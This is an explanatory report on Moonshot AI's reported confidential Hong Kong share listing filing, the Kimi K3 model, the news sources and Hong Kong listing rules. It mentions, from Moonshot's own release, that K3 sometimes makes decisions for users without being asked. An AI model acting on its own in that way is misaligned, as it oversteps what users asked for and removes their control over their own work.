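# Moonshot AI's Confidential Filing for a Hong Kong Share Listing, September 2026

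## Moonshot AI and the Kimi K3 model

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and sells them under the name Kimi. In the first week of September 2026, several news organisations reported that it had filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong. *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that the company aimed to raise $3 billion, while *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of up to $5 billion.

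An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Before an IPO, the shares are held mostly by founders and private investors, and outsiders see little of the company's accounts. Moonshot was still private ten weeks after the September reports. Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a profile for investors, cites a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November 2026 that the company was still reorganising itself for a potential listing.

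### The company

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University in Beijing who had played in a rock band with him. But Wallstreetcn's July 2026 report, *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*, lists Zhang Yutong as a co-founder and leaves Wu out. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is Yang's English nickname.

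Yang, born in 1992, studied computer science at Tsinghua and completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, working at Google and Meta during his studies. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (Bloomberg, 2026) also describes him as a former Tsinghua professor. Researchers knew him for two papers on language models, XLNet and Transformer-XL. Language models at the time processed text in fixed blocks and could not use what came before the current block. Transformer-XL carried information over from one block to the next. Long inputs became the selling point of Yang's company. The first Kimi chatbot, released in October 2023, accepted about 200,000 Chinese characters in a single conversation, far more than most rivals did.

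Before Moonshot, he co-founded Recurrent AI, which made software for sales teams, while he was a doctoral student. In 2024, five of Recurrent's investors took a dispute over his departure to arbitration in Hong Kong. The Daily Telegraph later reported a settlement.

Moonshot's investors are mainly Chinese internet companies, venture capital firms and, more recently, the Chinese state. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, led a large round in February 2024 that left it with about 36 percent of the company, even though its own Qwen models compete with Kimi. Later rounds have presumably diluted that share. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, invested in August 2024. Among the venture firms, CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) lists 5Y, IDG, HSG (formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital), Capital Today and ZhenFund.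 State investment began in May 2026, when the state-owned telephone operator China Mobile and Tsinghua Capital joined a round led by the investment arm of Meituan, a food-delivery company, according to Wallstreetcn. China Money Network also lists the private equity firm CPE as a recent investor.

Yang at first preferred private funding to a listing. On 31 December 2025 he told staff in an internal letter that Moonshot was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term", The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) reported. In a longer excerpt quoted by Wallstreetcn, he argued that the company could still raise more from private investors than from the stock market, and that each of its last two private rounds had raised more than most IPOs do.

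Two of Moonshot's closest Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu (which trades internationally as Z.ai), listed in Hong Kong in early January. By late March Moonshot was considering a listing too, though the talks might not have led to one, according to a Bloomberg report that China Daily (2026) carried. In July it sent its shareholders a resolution to approve a listing. Wallstreetcn attributes the hurry to Yang's view that the period in which a company can profit from a breakthrough model, in this case K3, ends sooner than most people expect.

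### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company's release, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and most news reports repeated that number without saying what it counts.

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for doing arithmetic with them. The parameters start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the model, have it guess what comes next at every point, measure how wrong each guess was, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The final values are the model's weights. Everything the model can do depends on them, so anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them has the model.

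K3 processes and produces text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. The industry measures nearly everything in tokens, including the usage it bills for. K3's predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). K3's context window, the amount of material it can consider at once, is one million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. The model also accepts images and video.

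K3 has almost three times as many parameters as K2, which had one trillion. A chart accompanying *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an explainer from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists the next-largest open model, from DeepSeek, at 1.6 trillion. Moonshot claims only that K3 is the largest open model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their flagship models, so nobody outside those companies can compare them with K3.

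K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, so its total parameter count is a poor guide to what it costs to run. Moonshot split much of the model into 896 blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks 16 of them to process each token. K2 worked the same way, with about 32 billion of its trillion parameters active at any moment. The total parameter count determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, but the arithmetic for each token depends on the active parameters, so a company can triple a model's size without tripling the cost of every answer.

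Moonshot also estimates that K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 in "scaling", meaning the capability gained from a given amount of computation. If the estimate is right, the improvement matters a good deal, because Moonshot cannot freely buy the best American chips.

The release is fairly restrained about K3's quality for a marketing document. Moonshot ranked K3 behind two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the others it tested. It also listed some faults. K3's output can become unstable if a user switches to it from another model mid-session, and because its training concentrated on long, difficult tasks, it sometimes makes decisions for the user without being asked. Moonshot has since replaced K3 as its top model with K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, but K3 was the current model when the company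 filed, and that summer's valuation talks depended on it.

For its first eleven days, the public could use K3 but not download it. On 27 July the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, along with a technical report and three pieces of the software it had used in training, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai. That made K3 an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, subject to its licence. Users can also train it further on their own data. A copy on an American company's servers works without any connection to Moonshot, which has no technical means of withdrawing it.

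Many news reports call open-weight models "open-source." In ordinary software, that term implies that people receive what they need to rebuild the program, which for a language model would include the training data. Open weights are closer to a finished program that comes with permission to modify it.

### Earning money from a free download

Investors put billions of dollars into Moonshot although it gives its main product away, partly because a model this big is hard to run, even for those who have the weights. Moonshot stores the weights in a compact format of about four bits per parameter, but the 2.8 trillion parameters still take up about 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of any single AI chip. The company recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 or more such chips. A hobbyist cannot do that. A mid-sized business could rent the machines, but it would pay for them around the clock,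 including when its staff weren't using them. Most customers are better off paying someone who already runs the model and spreads the cost over thousands of users.

Moonshot sells access to K3 in several forms. Consumers can buy tiered subscriptions to the Kimi chatbot. Software developers pay to use the API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to K3 and receive its answers. Moonshot bills API use by the token, and at launch it charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. At those prices, sending K3 200,000 tokens of contracts and getting back a 10,000-token summary would cost 75 cents.

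Moonshot also offers agents, products in which the model uses other software to carry out tasks with many steps. Kimi Code writes and edits programs from a developer's command line. Kimi Work, released in June 2026, is a desktop application for office tasks such as preparing research reports and presentations. Kimi Enterprise, for organisations, adds privacy terms and tools for managing staff accounts.

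The obvious weakness in this plan is that another company can download K3, run it on its own machines and undercut Moonshot's price. Moonshot's protection is K3's licence, which requires businesses that earn large sums from selling access to the model to agree to share revenue with Moonshot. In September 2026 Moonshot was discussing such arrangements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Money Network, which also reported that demand for K3 had strained the company's computing capacity. Moonshot had run short of capacity before, in March 2024, when a rush of new users knocked out the Kimi chatbot for two days. Having cloud companies host K3 would also let Moonshot earn income from customers it doesn't have the chips to serve.

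Giving the weights away also promotes Moonshot's models and sometimes gets them into other companies' products. The maker of the American coding tool Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built on a Kimi model, and it offered K3 to its users on the day the model was announced, Wallstreetcn reports. It is harder to establish how much any of this earns, because Moonshot has published no accounts showing how its income divides between subscriptions, the API and licence fees. Investors would need that breakdown to judge whether the free download helps or hurts the paid business.

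### The banks and the prospectus

Such a breakdown would probably appear in the prospectus, the document in which a company selling shares sets out its accounts, owners, risks and plans. A company applying to list in Hong Kong submits a draft prospectus with its application. Moonshot's application is confidential, so the exchange and the regulators have the draft, but the public cannot yet read it.

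Hong Kong requires every listing applicant to appoint at least one sponsor, a licensed firm, usually an investment bank, that investigates the company, helps prepare the application and answers to the regulators for the quality of that work. An underwriting bank finds buyers for the new shares for a fee and agrees to buy any that are left over. The same bank often acts as both sponsor and underwriter. Hong Kong also has overall coordinators, banks that manage investors' orders and advise the company on the share price.

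Constantin, following Bloomberg, names China International Capital Corporation (CICC), Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs as sponsors and Bank of America as overall coordinator. Banks normally sign underwriting agreements close to the sale, when the size and price of the offering are nearly settled. Moonshot's offering was far from that stage in September 2026, so Constantin's statement that Western banks "are underwriting the result" is a little early. A sponsor risks its reputation and its standing with regulators, but the role does not oblige it to buy any shares.

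Moonshot has not confirmed the filing or the list of banks. It told reporters that it had no comment and nothing to disclose, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* (2026). Nearly all the facts about the share sale therefore come from people who spoke to journalists on condition of anonymity, while the facts about K3 come from documents that Moonshot signed and published.

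## What was reported about the filing, and by whom

LatePost, a Chinese business publication, first reported the filing on Wednesday 2 September 2026. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, a short item for American readers, credits LatePost. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, had published *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026) by ten that evening, Beijing time. That brief was written by an AI model and dates the application to 2 September. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), based on a story from the Hong Kong news site HK01, says only that the filing was made "this week". The vaguer date is safer, since the AI-written brief may give the day of the news as the day of the filing.

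Moonshot had reportedly submitted an A1 application, the form that starts the Hong Kong listing process. Three people told Reuters about the filing. On Thursday IFR, a news service for people who work on share and bond sales, also reported it, citing people familiar with the matter, according to The Standard. Bloomberg reported the filing on Friday, citing its own unnamed sources.

At least three newsrooms besides LatePost had their own sources. Those sources may overlap, because a company preparing an IPO deals with a fairly small group of banks, law firms and investors, and one person there could have spoken to several reporters in the same week. Even so, the filing's existence is the best-supported claim in the coverage.

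DoNews quotes Moonshot's reply as "不予置评，暂无披露信息", or "no comment; no information to disclose for now". The reply is weak evidence of whether Moonshot had filed. Hong Kong restricts what a company may say publicly about a share sale before its prospectus is out, so an applicant would probably answer this way, as would a company that had not applied and didn't want to discuss it.

### Three billion dollars or five

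The $3 billion figure predates the filing by a month. On 3 August the newswire Cailian Press reported in a one-sentence item that Moonshot might apply that month and raise about $3 billion. The item is available as 东方财富网's *月之暗面计划最早于本月内提交香港IPO申请* (2026). KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* attributes both claims to IFR, which repeated the figure on 3 September. Reuters cited one person for the $3 billion target and two for a valuation of about $50 billion.

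IFR and Reuters may not be independent confirmations of the figure. KrASIA describes IFR as a Reuters publication, and news services in the same company sometimes share reporting, so the figure could have come from two people or from one. IFR at least did not change it between August and September.

The $5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, which reported on 4 September that Moonshot was considering raising up to that amount. Other outlets soon repeated it, some without attribution. At 19:54 Beijing time the same day, the Chinese financial site 金融界 published *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026), a two-line item from the information service Gelonghui that gave the same amount and the same four banks but credited only "market news". A reader who saw both reports could think that two outlets had learned of the $5 billion separately.

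Constantin's article for the technology site The Next Web put the $5 billion figure in its headline but was more careful in the text. She credited Bloomberg, noted that reports a day earlier had been closer to $3 billion, and advised treating $5 billion as the latest version of a number "still being briefed", meaning that people close to the deal were still giving it to journalists.

The two figures may not conflict, because IFR gave an estimate and Bloomberg an upper limit. Companies normally settle the size of an offering late, once the banks know how much investors want to buy. If investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion before the sale, $3 billion would buy them roughly 6 percent of the company and $5 billion roughly 9 percent. Either amount would be far more than its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax planned to raise in their January listings. The Star reported targets of HK$4.35 billion for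 Zhipu and HK$4.19 billion for MiniMax, about $1.1 billion in total.

### The banks

Bloomberg is also the source for the full list of four banks. Constantin repeated the list and wrote that The Next Web had not verified it.

Bloomberg had already reported in late March, in a story carried by China Daily, that Moonshot was talking to CICC and Goldman Sachs about working on an offering. Goldman and Moonshot declined to comment then, and CICC did not respond. The evidence for these two banks is stronger than for Deutsche Bank and Bank of America, which were named only in the September report, though both reports come from the same news organisation. A published prospectus would settle the question, because it has to name the sponsors.

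### The months before September

The reported filing came eight months after Yang Zhilin told staff in a letter that there was no hurry to list. Some coverage treated the filing as a reversal. It was partly one, though Yang had spoken only of the short term, and The Star noted in January that Moonshot had not ruled out a later listing.

CnTechPost reported that Moonshot emailed its shareholders in the week of 19 May about reorganising the company for a Hong Kong listing. In July it sent them a resolution to approve a listing. According to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, the company had been preparing before K3 came out, so the model's success probably did more to speed up the plan than to prompt it.

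On 29 July Moonshot's Beijing company changed its public registration to become a joint-stock company, the form Chinese law requires for selling shares to the public. 钛媒体's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记，市场主体类型变更为股份有限公司* reported the change the next day, and also that the register newly listed Zhang Yutong as a director and Song Sijia as head of finance. The entry doesn't mention an IPO, and companies can convert for other reasons, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence here that don't depend on an anonymous source.

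Five days later, IFR reported an application in August, and a person familiar with the matter told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that the report was untrue. TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO this* (2026) noted the same day that the denial came from a single source and that the company had announced nothing.

Other reports soon dropped this distinction. Later in August, KrASIA wrote that Moonshot itself had called the report inaccurate, and on 3 September TechNode wrote that the company had said the August rumour was untrue. Moonshot may have issued its own denial in the meantime, but the account from the day itself is more careful, so it would be a mistake to say flatly that Moonshot denied the August report.

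The denial also covered only an application in August and did not rule out a later one. If Moonshot filed in the first days of September, the unnamed person was right and IFR was wrong by a few days. But the week of the reported filing began on Monday 31 August, so IFR may have been right.

IPO Zaozhidao, a Chinese outlet that covers new listings, did better than either, reporting in early August that Moonshot would apply by 30 September. 杨 (2026) relayed this in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*, along with a Financial Times report on the company's restructuring. IPO Zaozhidao also knew what Moonshot had told investors about the closing date of its last private funding round, which suggests that the outlet's source was involved in that round.

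At the time of the August reports, Moonshot was raising private money at a valuation of about $50 billion, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported on 5 August. Buyers will pay more for private shares if they expect to be able to sell them on an exchange within months, so anyone placing shares in the round gained from talk of a large and early IPO. This doesn't show that the reports' sources exaggerated, but it is a reason to give less weight to their optimistic dates than to their account of steps already taken.

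### A second listing in Shanghai

On 10 September the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited two people in reporting that Moonshot might list in Shanghai as well as in Hong Kong. *消息称月之暗面考虑港沪两地双重上市* (杨, 2026) gives their accounts separately. One person said that Moonshot, after discussing the Hong Kong offering with investors in July, had indicated that it wanted to list on the mainland afterwards. The other named the likely venue, the Shanghai exchange's STAR Market for technology companies, and expected talks about it to start soon.

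The first person said the Shanghai listing would come after the one in Hong Kong, although several headlines used the term "dual listing", which suggests two sales at once. The sources suggested two motives, the weak share prices of AI companies in Hong Kong and the many other companies applying to list there. In *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, Ruberry (2026) added Moonshot's need for cash.

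Within hours, an unnamed insider told STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, that the report was untrue. The August denial took the same form. DoNews relayed the new denial in a brief, *月之暗面否认两地上市传闻* (2026), whose headline attributes it to Moonshot, although the text attributes it only to the insider. The brief also states that the company's recent activities did not include any preparation for an IPO, which contradicts DoNews' own brief of 2 September. DoNews discloses in a disclaimer that an AI model wrote both briefs.

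Two anonymous people reported the Shanghai plan and one denied it. The August episode shows that a bare "untrue" can rule out very little, since the insider might have been disputing only the timing or the word "plan". The Post's sources, however, described nothing firmer than an intention. A Shanghai listing is best treated as an idea that Moonshot had mentioned to investors, with no sign yet of an application.

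### Where the offering stood in December 2026

In early October, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was heading for a Hong Kong IPO in the first quarter of 2027. An Arabic version with Bloomberg's byline appeared in the Emirati newspaper البيان as *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026), and Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) gave the same timetable on 6 October.

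A day later, Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reported that Moonshot could begin sounding out investors that month and that the upper figure was still $5 billion. Kitson also reported that Chinese government agencies had opened data-security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could change both the date and the amount. Kitson does not name the agencies or say what they were looking for, so it is hard to tell how serious an obstacle this is.

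The expected date of the listing had been drifting for months:

| Report | Source | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Bloomberg | As soon as within six months |
| 21 July | Bloomberg, via Quartz (2026) | Possibly before the end of 2026 |
| 8 August | Financial Times, via 杨 | Perhaps not until 2027 (two people); sooner if regulators are satisfied (one person) |
| August | IPO Zaozhidao, via KrASIA | End of 2026 or first quarter of 2027 |
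| 3 September | IFR, via The Standard | Fourth quarter of 2026 or first quarter of 2027 |
| 4 September | Bloomberg, via Constantin | As soon as 2026 |
| 10 September | South China Morning Post, via 杨 | First quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
| 6 October | Bloomberg, via البيان | First quarter of 2027 |

The reports before 10 September all left open a listing in 2026, but those of 10 September and 6 October did not. Moonshot never announced a date, so this was a change in what unnamed sources expected rather than a delay. The two sources who told the Financial Times in August that the listing might have to wait until 2027 now look the best informed. They were talking about the company's restructuring, which was still under way in mid-November, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Sacra cites.

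As of 6 December 2026, the press had not reported a published prospectus, a share price or a firm listing date. It also had not reported that Moonshot had withdrawn its application, changed its banks or applied in Shanghai. A prospectus would appear first on the Hong Kong exchange's website, so news reports could miss it at first, but the press follows Moonshot closely enough that it would probably notice before long. With less than four weeks of the year left, a listing in 2026 looks very unlikely.

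## What a confidential filing in Hong Kong is

A company that files confidentially in Hong Kong submits the same A1 application as any other company, but its draft prospectus is not published. In a public filing, the draft appears on the stock exchange's website when the company applies, with some details blacked out.

Moonshot's reported filing only placed it among the companies waiting for approval to list. The exchange was processing about 610 applications on 20 November 2026, according to figures from the accounting firm EY in Xinhua's *Hong Kong IPO proceeds set to hit 5-year high in 2026* (2026). If the exchange's listing committee approves an application, it does so months after the company applies. The company's banks must then collect orders from investors and agree a price before it can sell any shares. The company is listed on the day its shares start trading.

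### Who may file confidentially

Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing (HKEX), which owns the stock exchange, set out the history in a March 2026 consultation paper. From October 2013, Hong Kong made nearly every applicant publish its draft. The city's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), suggested this because it expected better first drafts if the public could see them. Certain companies already listed abroad were the main exception. Others could ask for a waiver, for instance if publication would break the law in their home country.

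On 6 May 2025 the exchange and the SFC began letting biotech firms and "specialist technology companies" file confidentially, according to HKEX's *Joint Announcement on Launch of Technology Enterprises Channel* (2025). Through the channel, called TECH, a team at the exchange helps such companies understand the rules before they apply. TECH had received more than 50 enquiries by the end of 2025, according to HKEX's *Listing Committee Report 2025*.

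Specialist technology companies can list under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which opened in 2023 to businesses in fields such as AI, chips and robotics. A company whose specialist business had revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest audited year needs an expected market value of at least HK$4 billion, about $510 million. A company with less revenue needs at least HK$8 billion and must spend a larger share of its budget on research. The exchange lowered these minimums from HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion for three years from 1 September 2024, the South China Morning Post reported. A company without profits can also use the ordinary route if it is worth at least HK$4 billion and has at least HK$500 million in revenue.

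Moonshot's reported $50 billion valuation is dozens of times the minimum for any of these market-value tests. The company has not published the audited accounts needed to tell whether it passes the revenue tests. The September reports did not say which chapter it had applied under.

On 24 July 2026 the exchange opened confidential filing to all new applicants, whichever listing chapter they use. 88 percent of respondents had supported the change, according to HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026). The exchange also let companies that qualify for the ordinary route choose Chapter 18C instead, which the old rules had forbidden, according to HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026). Moonshot reportedly applied less than six weeks later, so it needed neither special status nor a waiver to file confidentially.

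Most applicants in Hong Kong now seem to file confidentially, so Moonshot's choice to do so is weak evidence that it had something unusual to hide. *IPO月报｜11月A股首发上会数略有回升* (王, 2026) reports one company filing in Hong Kong in November, the latest in a run of monthly lows. The exchange's figures show 35 new applications in October for its Main Board, the market for larger companies. The months differ, but the gap is so wide that 王's count probably covers only applicants that published their drafts.

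In the July reform, HKEX also renamed the procedure "non-public filing" and dropped a provision that had let it order a company to publish its draft if news of a confidential application leaked. The exchange therefore no longer had this express power when LatePost broke the Moonshot story in September.

The limits on publicity still apply. If an applicant promotes its share sale using material the exchange has not yet reviewed, the exchange can stop work on the application and delay the timetable until the effect of the promotion wears off.

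### From application to first trade

The draft prospectus has to be "substantially complete" when it is filed. If it isn't, the exchange returns the application, names the company and its advisers on its website, gives its reasons and bars a new application for eight weeks. This applies to confidential filings too. The exchange rarely returns applications, and returned one in the first ten months of 2026.

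The exchange and the SFC then send written questions, usually in at least two rounds, and the company and its banks revise the draft. Once the exchange has few questions left, it tells the company in a "hearing bundle letter" to prepare its papers for the listing committee.

A mainland company also needs clearance from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). It must file with the CSRC within three working days of applying in Hong Kong, so the two reviews happen at the same time. The listing committee will not hear the application until the company has its approvals from other regulators.

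After the hearing, the company must publish a near-final prospectus, officially called the Post Hearing Information Pack, before its banks start formally taking orders or give institutional investors a draft prospectus. It names its overall coordinators the same day. The final prospectus follows, and the public can order shares for a few days while the banks collect larger orders from institutions.

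| Stage | What becomes public | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| A1 application and draft prospectus | Nothing, unless the exchange returns it | Start of the process |
| Questions from the exchange and the SFC | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish a draft | About 116 business days to the hearing bundle letter |
| CSRC clearance | A notice on the CSRC's website; confidential applicants can ask for a delay | Officially 20 working days once the papers are complete; questions can add months |
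| Listing committee hearing | Nothing on the day | One meeting |
| Post-hearing document | Accounts, owners, risks and banks | Often within days of the hearing |
| Orders from investors | Final prospectus, with the number of shares and a price or price range | Three to four business days for the public |
| Pricing | Final price and the level of demand | About two business days before trading |
| First day of trading | The market's own price | About 18 business days after the hearing |

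The 116 days is the median for the 181 applications that reached the listing committee in the year to 30 October 2026, according to HKEX's *Progress Report for New Listing Applications* (2026). The exchange accounted for a median of 36 business days, and the companies, their banks and other outside parties for 79.

In 2025 the median total was 92 business days and the exchange's part was 32, according to HKEX's *Report on Initial Public Offering Applications, Delisting and Suspensions (December 2025)* (2025). Most of the slowdown has therefore been on the applicants' side. HKEX acknowledges that a surge in applications has pushed some of its own reviews past its target times.

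If the exchange accepted Moonshot's application in the first days of September and the review took the median time, the hearing bundle letter would arrive in the second half of February 2027. With another 18 business days between hearing and listing, trading would start in the second half of March at the earliest. That only just fits the first-quarter listing Bloomberg reported in October. The median is also slightly optimistic because it leaves out applications that never reached a hearing.

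### Zhipu's path to its January listing

Zhipu took its first public step towards a listing in April 2025, when it registered with the CSRC's Beijing office for the coaching period that precedes a mainland IPO. It later applied to list in Hong Kong. The exchange did not publish Zhipu's application draft, so the public record of that application starts with the post-hearing document of 19 December 2025, near the end of the process.

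Zhipu opened its share offer on 30 December at a fixed price of HK$116.20 and closed it on 5 January. Trading began on 8 January 2026. Investors had 17 days, over Christmas and New Year, to study a company whose full accounts they had never seen before and decide whether to order shares. MiniMax took about as long, publishing its post-hearing document on 21 December and starting trading on 9 January.

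If Moonshot's offering follows this pattern, the public will first see its accounts about three weeks before the shares trade.

### What secrecy gives the company and costs investors

Companies told the exchange that publishing an early draft could expose their strategy and technology to competitors. Moonshot was reportedly discussing revenue sharing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A published draft would have shown them what it earned and what it spent on computing, which might have weakened its bargaining position. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other competitors could have read the draft too.

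Filing confidentially also makes it less embarrassing for a company to abandon a listing. If it applies publicly and then gives up, its prospectus stays online, where customers and future investors can find it.

Investors mainly lose time, because under the old system analysts could start work on a company months before the sale. They could also compare the first draft with the post-hearing version to see what had changed during the regulators' review, such as a new warning about a lawsuit or a different way of counting revenue. One respondent to the consultation asked for the original draft to be published with the post-hearing document. HKEX refused, saying readers might not know which version to rely on. That reason is not very convincing, since Hong Kong investors had dealt with two versions for more than a decade.

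HKEX's better argument is that early drafts change a lot, while the post-hearing document is close to final, so analysts can rely on it more. It also noted that the United States, Britain and Singapore do not require publication at the application stage. In its March paper, HKEX added that confidential drafts had been no worse than public ones and that nobody had complained about a lack of time. But only a limited group of companies could file confidentially then, and HKEX was assessing its own proposal while competing with other exchanges for listings.

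Some respondents wanted guidance on an adequate interval between the post-hearing document and the final prospectus, but HKEX decided not to set a minimum. A company can still publish an updated draft during the review, and Moonshot could do this if it wanted to attract a wider group of investors early.

### How often applications fail

The exchange almost never rejects an application, but many end without a listing. By 31 August 2026 it had handled 816 Main Board applications that year, according to HKEX's *Report on Initial Public Offering Applications, Delisting and Suspensions (August 2026)* (2026). Of these, 104 had led to a listing, 191 had ended without one, and most of the rest were still under review. The exchange had rejected none and returned at most one, so in nearly all of the 191 cases the company withdrew or let the application lapse.

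Companies that reach the listing committee nearly always succeed. HKEX reports that the committee considered 133 applications in 2025 and approved all of them. Weak applicants drop out earlier, while they are still answering questions.

The figure of 191 overstates the number of failures, though. Until August 2026 every application lapsed after six months, and the median applicant needed about five months to reach the hearing bundle letter, so many companies ran out of time. If a company reapplies within three months of a lapse, the exchange treats the new application as a continuation of the old one.

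On 21 August 2026 the exchange began extending the limit to 12 months for eligible applications, according to HKEX's *The Exchange to Extend Validity Period of New Listing Applications* (2026). An applicant loses the extension if the regulators suspend their review or send a formal letter raising major concerns, unless the applicant resolves the problem within the first six months. Some changes of sponsor during the extension also end the application immediately. The regulators had suspended 16 reviews as of 31 December 2025, according to an SFC circular summarised in Caproasia's *Hong Kong*.

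The extension could matter to Moonshot. Under the old limit, an application filed in early September would have lapsed in early March 2027, shortly before a company moving at the median pace would start trading. It now stays valid until September 2027. If Moonshot withdrew before then, the exchange would have no published draft to mark as inactive, so news of the withdrawal would probably have to come from unnamed sources again.

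## Moving the company's legal home to mainland China

Reuters reported in September that Moonshot had to give up its offshore incorporation and become a mainland company before it could file. The Information also described an overhaul of the company's overseas holding structure after Chinese regulators made new demands. The old structure would probably not have prevented a filing a year earlier, since MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with a very similar one.

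### Who owns what

Suppose that a founder called Li owns 60 percent of a Beijing chatbot business and a fund in Singapore owns 40 percent.

In a red-chip structure, Li and the fund hold their shares in a company registered offshore, often in the Cayman Islands. The Cayman company owns a Hong Kong company, which owns the mainland subsidiary that runs the chatbot. When the business goes public, investors buy shares in the Cayman company.

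Chinese law treats that mainland subsidiary as foreign-owned, which is a problem in industries where China limits foreign ownership. Foreigners may own at most half of a company in most value-added telecoms services, a category that covers many internet businesses. Founders get around the limit with a version of the structure that relies on contracts, called a variable interest entity (VIE). Li personally owns a second mainland company, which holds the licences and runs the chatbot. The subsidiary signs contracts that give it the profits as service fees, Li's votes, a pledge over his shares and an option to buy them. The fund gets its 40 percent of the profits but owns no part of the company with the licences. If Li broke the contracts, a Chinese court might not enforce them, because they are meant to avoid Chinese ownership rules.

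An H-share listing does not require an offshore company. Li owns 60 percent of a mainland joint-stock company, and the fund owns 40 percent. The company sells new shares, called H shares, in Hong Kong.

The web portal Sina pioneered the contractual variant for its US listing in 2000, and Alibaba and Tencent later used it, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026). Venture funds that invest in dollars liked it because they could sell their offshore shares easily. The structure also saved tax and made it simpler to give founders extra votes and staff share options.

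Moonshot had a Cayman parent and VIE contracts, according to TNW's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reported that Yang Zhilin owned about 79 percent of the mainland company, while Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and others had put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side. Yang's stake was in the company that held the licences, and it doesn't measure his share of Moonshot's value. Alibaba alone had about 36 percent of Moonshot in early 2024.

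### What regulators changed in 2026

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) has reviewed red-chip listings systematically since 31 March 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing* (2023) took effect. The measures cover "direct" listings by mainland joint-stock companies and "indirect" listings through an offshore company. The law firm Seyfarth describes the test as "substance over form", meaning that a company that operates mainly in mainland China must file with the CSRC wherever it is registered.

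Red chips' share of Chinese listings in Hong Kong was falling before the latest tightening. Red chips made up 31 of 69 listings in 2024 and 29 of 131 in 2025, according to figures from the law firm Han Kun in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes*.

The CSRC then began telling some applicants to move their legal home to the mainland before it would clear them. The Financial Times' *Chinese companies rush to dismantle ‘red-chip’ structures* dates the first instructions to January 2026, though a banker told ION Analytics that they went out in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) made the policy widely known on 17 March. Caixin reports that the CSRC disputed the story and denied banning VIEs, but Bloomberg had written only that regulators were discouraging red chips without banning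 them.

The CSRC agreed with Bloomberg on the main point, saying that some red chips had "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks" and that it had told a "small number" to dismantle their structures, according to Macau Daily Times. But a Beijing lawyer told the Financial Times that an estimated 70 to 80 percent of companies applying to list overseas had received such a request.

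The lawyer's figure can't be literally correct. GMT8 Press counted 186 companies that applied in Hong Kong between the start of 2026 and 18 March, and about 154 of them planned to issue H shares, so they had no red-chip structure to dismantle. The lawyer presumably meant 70 to 80 percent of red-chip applicants. GMT8 Press counted about 27 of those, which would make the estimate around 20 companies, and a regulator could fairly call that a small number.

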